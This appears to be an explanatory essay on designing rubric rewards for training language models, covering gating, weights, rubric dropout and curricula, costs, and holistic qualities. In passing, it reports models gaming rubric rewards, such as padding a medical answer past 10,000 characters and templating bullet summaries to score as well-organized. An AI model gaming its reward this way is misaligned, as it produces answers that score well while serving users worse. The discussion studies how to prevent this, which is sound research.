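The model trained on the summed score answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text. A reminder to drink water can add as much to a summed score as the right decision about urgent care, and it is much easier to learn.

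In the train note example, suppose a model gives the right time in 30% of its notes and a friendly greeting in 90%, independently. If each counts for half the reward, raising either figure by ten percentage points adds 0.05 to the average reward. If they are grouped, so that a note earns the reward only when it has both, ten more points on the time add $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, while ten more on the greeting add only $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$. Grouping therefore gives a larger reward for improving the part the model does worse.

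The table still gives only moderate support for gates. A single score for the whole list did about as well as the rewritten groups, so the damage seems to come from rewarding each criterion separately. No version matched the untrained model's appropriateness, although that model's cautious answers also missed most of what the rubrics required. In writing tasks, appropriateness rose by 16 points even under the plain sum, and the paper doesn't establish why.

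### Whether a rubric makes a task verifiable

A rubric does not by itself make an open-ended task verifiable, because a program can check each item but not how much each item should count. Suppose a developer grades the train notes on five things that a program can check: the note gives the right time, has at most 12 words, mentions the evening, uses the word "you" and uses a contraction. Note A gives the right time and passes one other item. Note B fails on the time but passes three other items, so it wins if all items have equal weight. If the right time counts three times as much as each other item, A wins by four points to three.

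The verdict on each item is the same in both cases, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The winner changed because the developer changed a weight, and nobody can find out what that weight should be by checking a timetable. The same is true of the choice of items. For example, a developer who thinks contractions are sloppy could subtract a point for them.

A note can also meet every item without being friendly. "Good you came tonight. Train's at 23:40. Go." gets full marks, but few people would find it friendly. A gate wouldn't help, since the note passes every item. The developer could add "Is the note friendly?" as a sixth item, but that question has no public test, and a "yes" from a language model isn't one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a more realistic example, in which a model opens every answer with a bulleted summary and so counts as "well-organized" whatever the summary contains.

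*Aligning Autoresearch* found that rubrics can even reverse the intended ranking. It removed a section from published papers, had leading models write a replacement, and graded both versions against model-generated rubrics. The models' text scored higher than the expert's every time. The rubrics listed content that a section ought to convey, so they rewarded text that summarised the whole paper and penalised experts for leaving things out on purpose.

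The researchers then revised the instructions for generating rubrics until the human text scored higher. A model trained on the new rubrics beat the model it started from 16 to 2 on paper sections and 19 to 1 on stories, in small blind comparisons that the researchers judged themselves. This is a promising way to choose criteria, but because it assumes that the experts' text is better, the rubrics can't be used to test whether it is.

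The best defense of rubrics is that people can read them. Nobody can look inside an ordinary reward model and find the weight it gives to contractions, but anyone who sees a rubric item about contractions can object to it. A developer can also test a rubric before training on it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports such a test, which used edited versions of the untrained model's medical answers, and the results were enough to predict problems. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

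This is an advantage, but it makes a rubric open to dispute rather than verifiable, and someone still has to settle the dispute. Coyne admits that his separate pipelines leave open how much each quality should count, but he points out that any single reward contains such weights, whether or not anyone chose them. He would ask of the weights, as of any other judgement, whether they should follow the designers' views, evidence, or the decision of a representative panel. The designers can probably decide the tone of a train note, but the case for a panel is stronger when the question is how much offence should count against usefulness.

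### Rubrics that change during training

Several methods from late 2026 are designed to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* hides random criteria at each step, so one template can't satisfy the same list every time. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) first trained models to write stories using a single criterion, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half the total weight. The original model compares pairs of stories on each criterion, so no story needs an absolute score.

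Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On an automatic story test, the method won 73.9% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 57.5% for training on a fixed rubric and 65.7% for dropping criteria at random. Changing the target seems to help, but people still wrote the criteria and chose the weights.

### What splitting costs

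Splitting a comparison into more questions takes more work. In Motwani and colleagues' method, the judge compares all 28 pairs in a group of eight answers on each of 13 criteria, which makes 364 comparisons for one prompt. They suggest using tournaments instead, which need fewer comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the stronger judge in their study cost much more to run than the weak one, which is partly why developers still use weak judges. Coyne accepts that at some point adding another pipeline will not be worth it.

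Checks that take little effort can offset some of this extra work. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of answers, and each answer independently has a 70% chance of passing its checks. Both answers pass in 4,900 pairs. In another 4,200, only one answer passes, so it wins. The developer can discard the remaining 900, where both fail. Asking people two questions about each of the 4,900 pairs takes 9,800 judgements, slightly fewer than asking one question about all 10,000. The saving disappears if an expert has to do the checks.

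### Qualities that belong to the whole

Some of what makes a text good depends on how its parts fit together. Note B ends "so no need to rush off", which is friendly only if there is time to stay. If a developer corrects 23:55 to 23:40 and changes nothing else, the note has the right time and a warm tone but may give bad advice. Someone who rated only the warmth could miss this, and so could someone who only checked the time against the timetable. Similarly, a condolence letter can have a kind opening, a fond memory and a gentle close that all repeat the same thought.

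For this reason, it makes sense to keep one overall question alongside the separate ones, but ask it only about answers that have passed the checks. Annotators can then compare two notes that both give the right time on everything else, including qualities nobody thought to list. They will still have mixed reasons for their choices, but they can no longer choose a note with the wrong time because it is warmer.

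If the answers people prefer overall keep scoring lower on every separate question, the developer has probably left something off the list. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) use overall preferences in roughly this way in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They found that as a model's total rubric score rose, its scores on some qualities fell. Their method compares answers on each quality separately and uses an overall preference signal to find qualities that the rubric doesn't cover. In chat, science and medicine, including those qualities generally produced better answers than training on a single reward or a sum of several.

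The developer still has to name a quality found this way before asking about it, and some qualities, such as comic voice, may be too hard to put into words. For those, the developer may have to ask the overall question without splitting it and choose carefully who answers.
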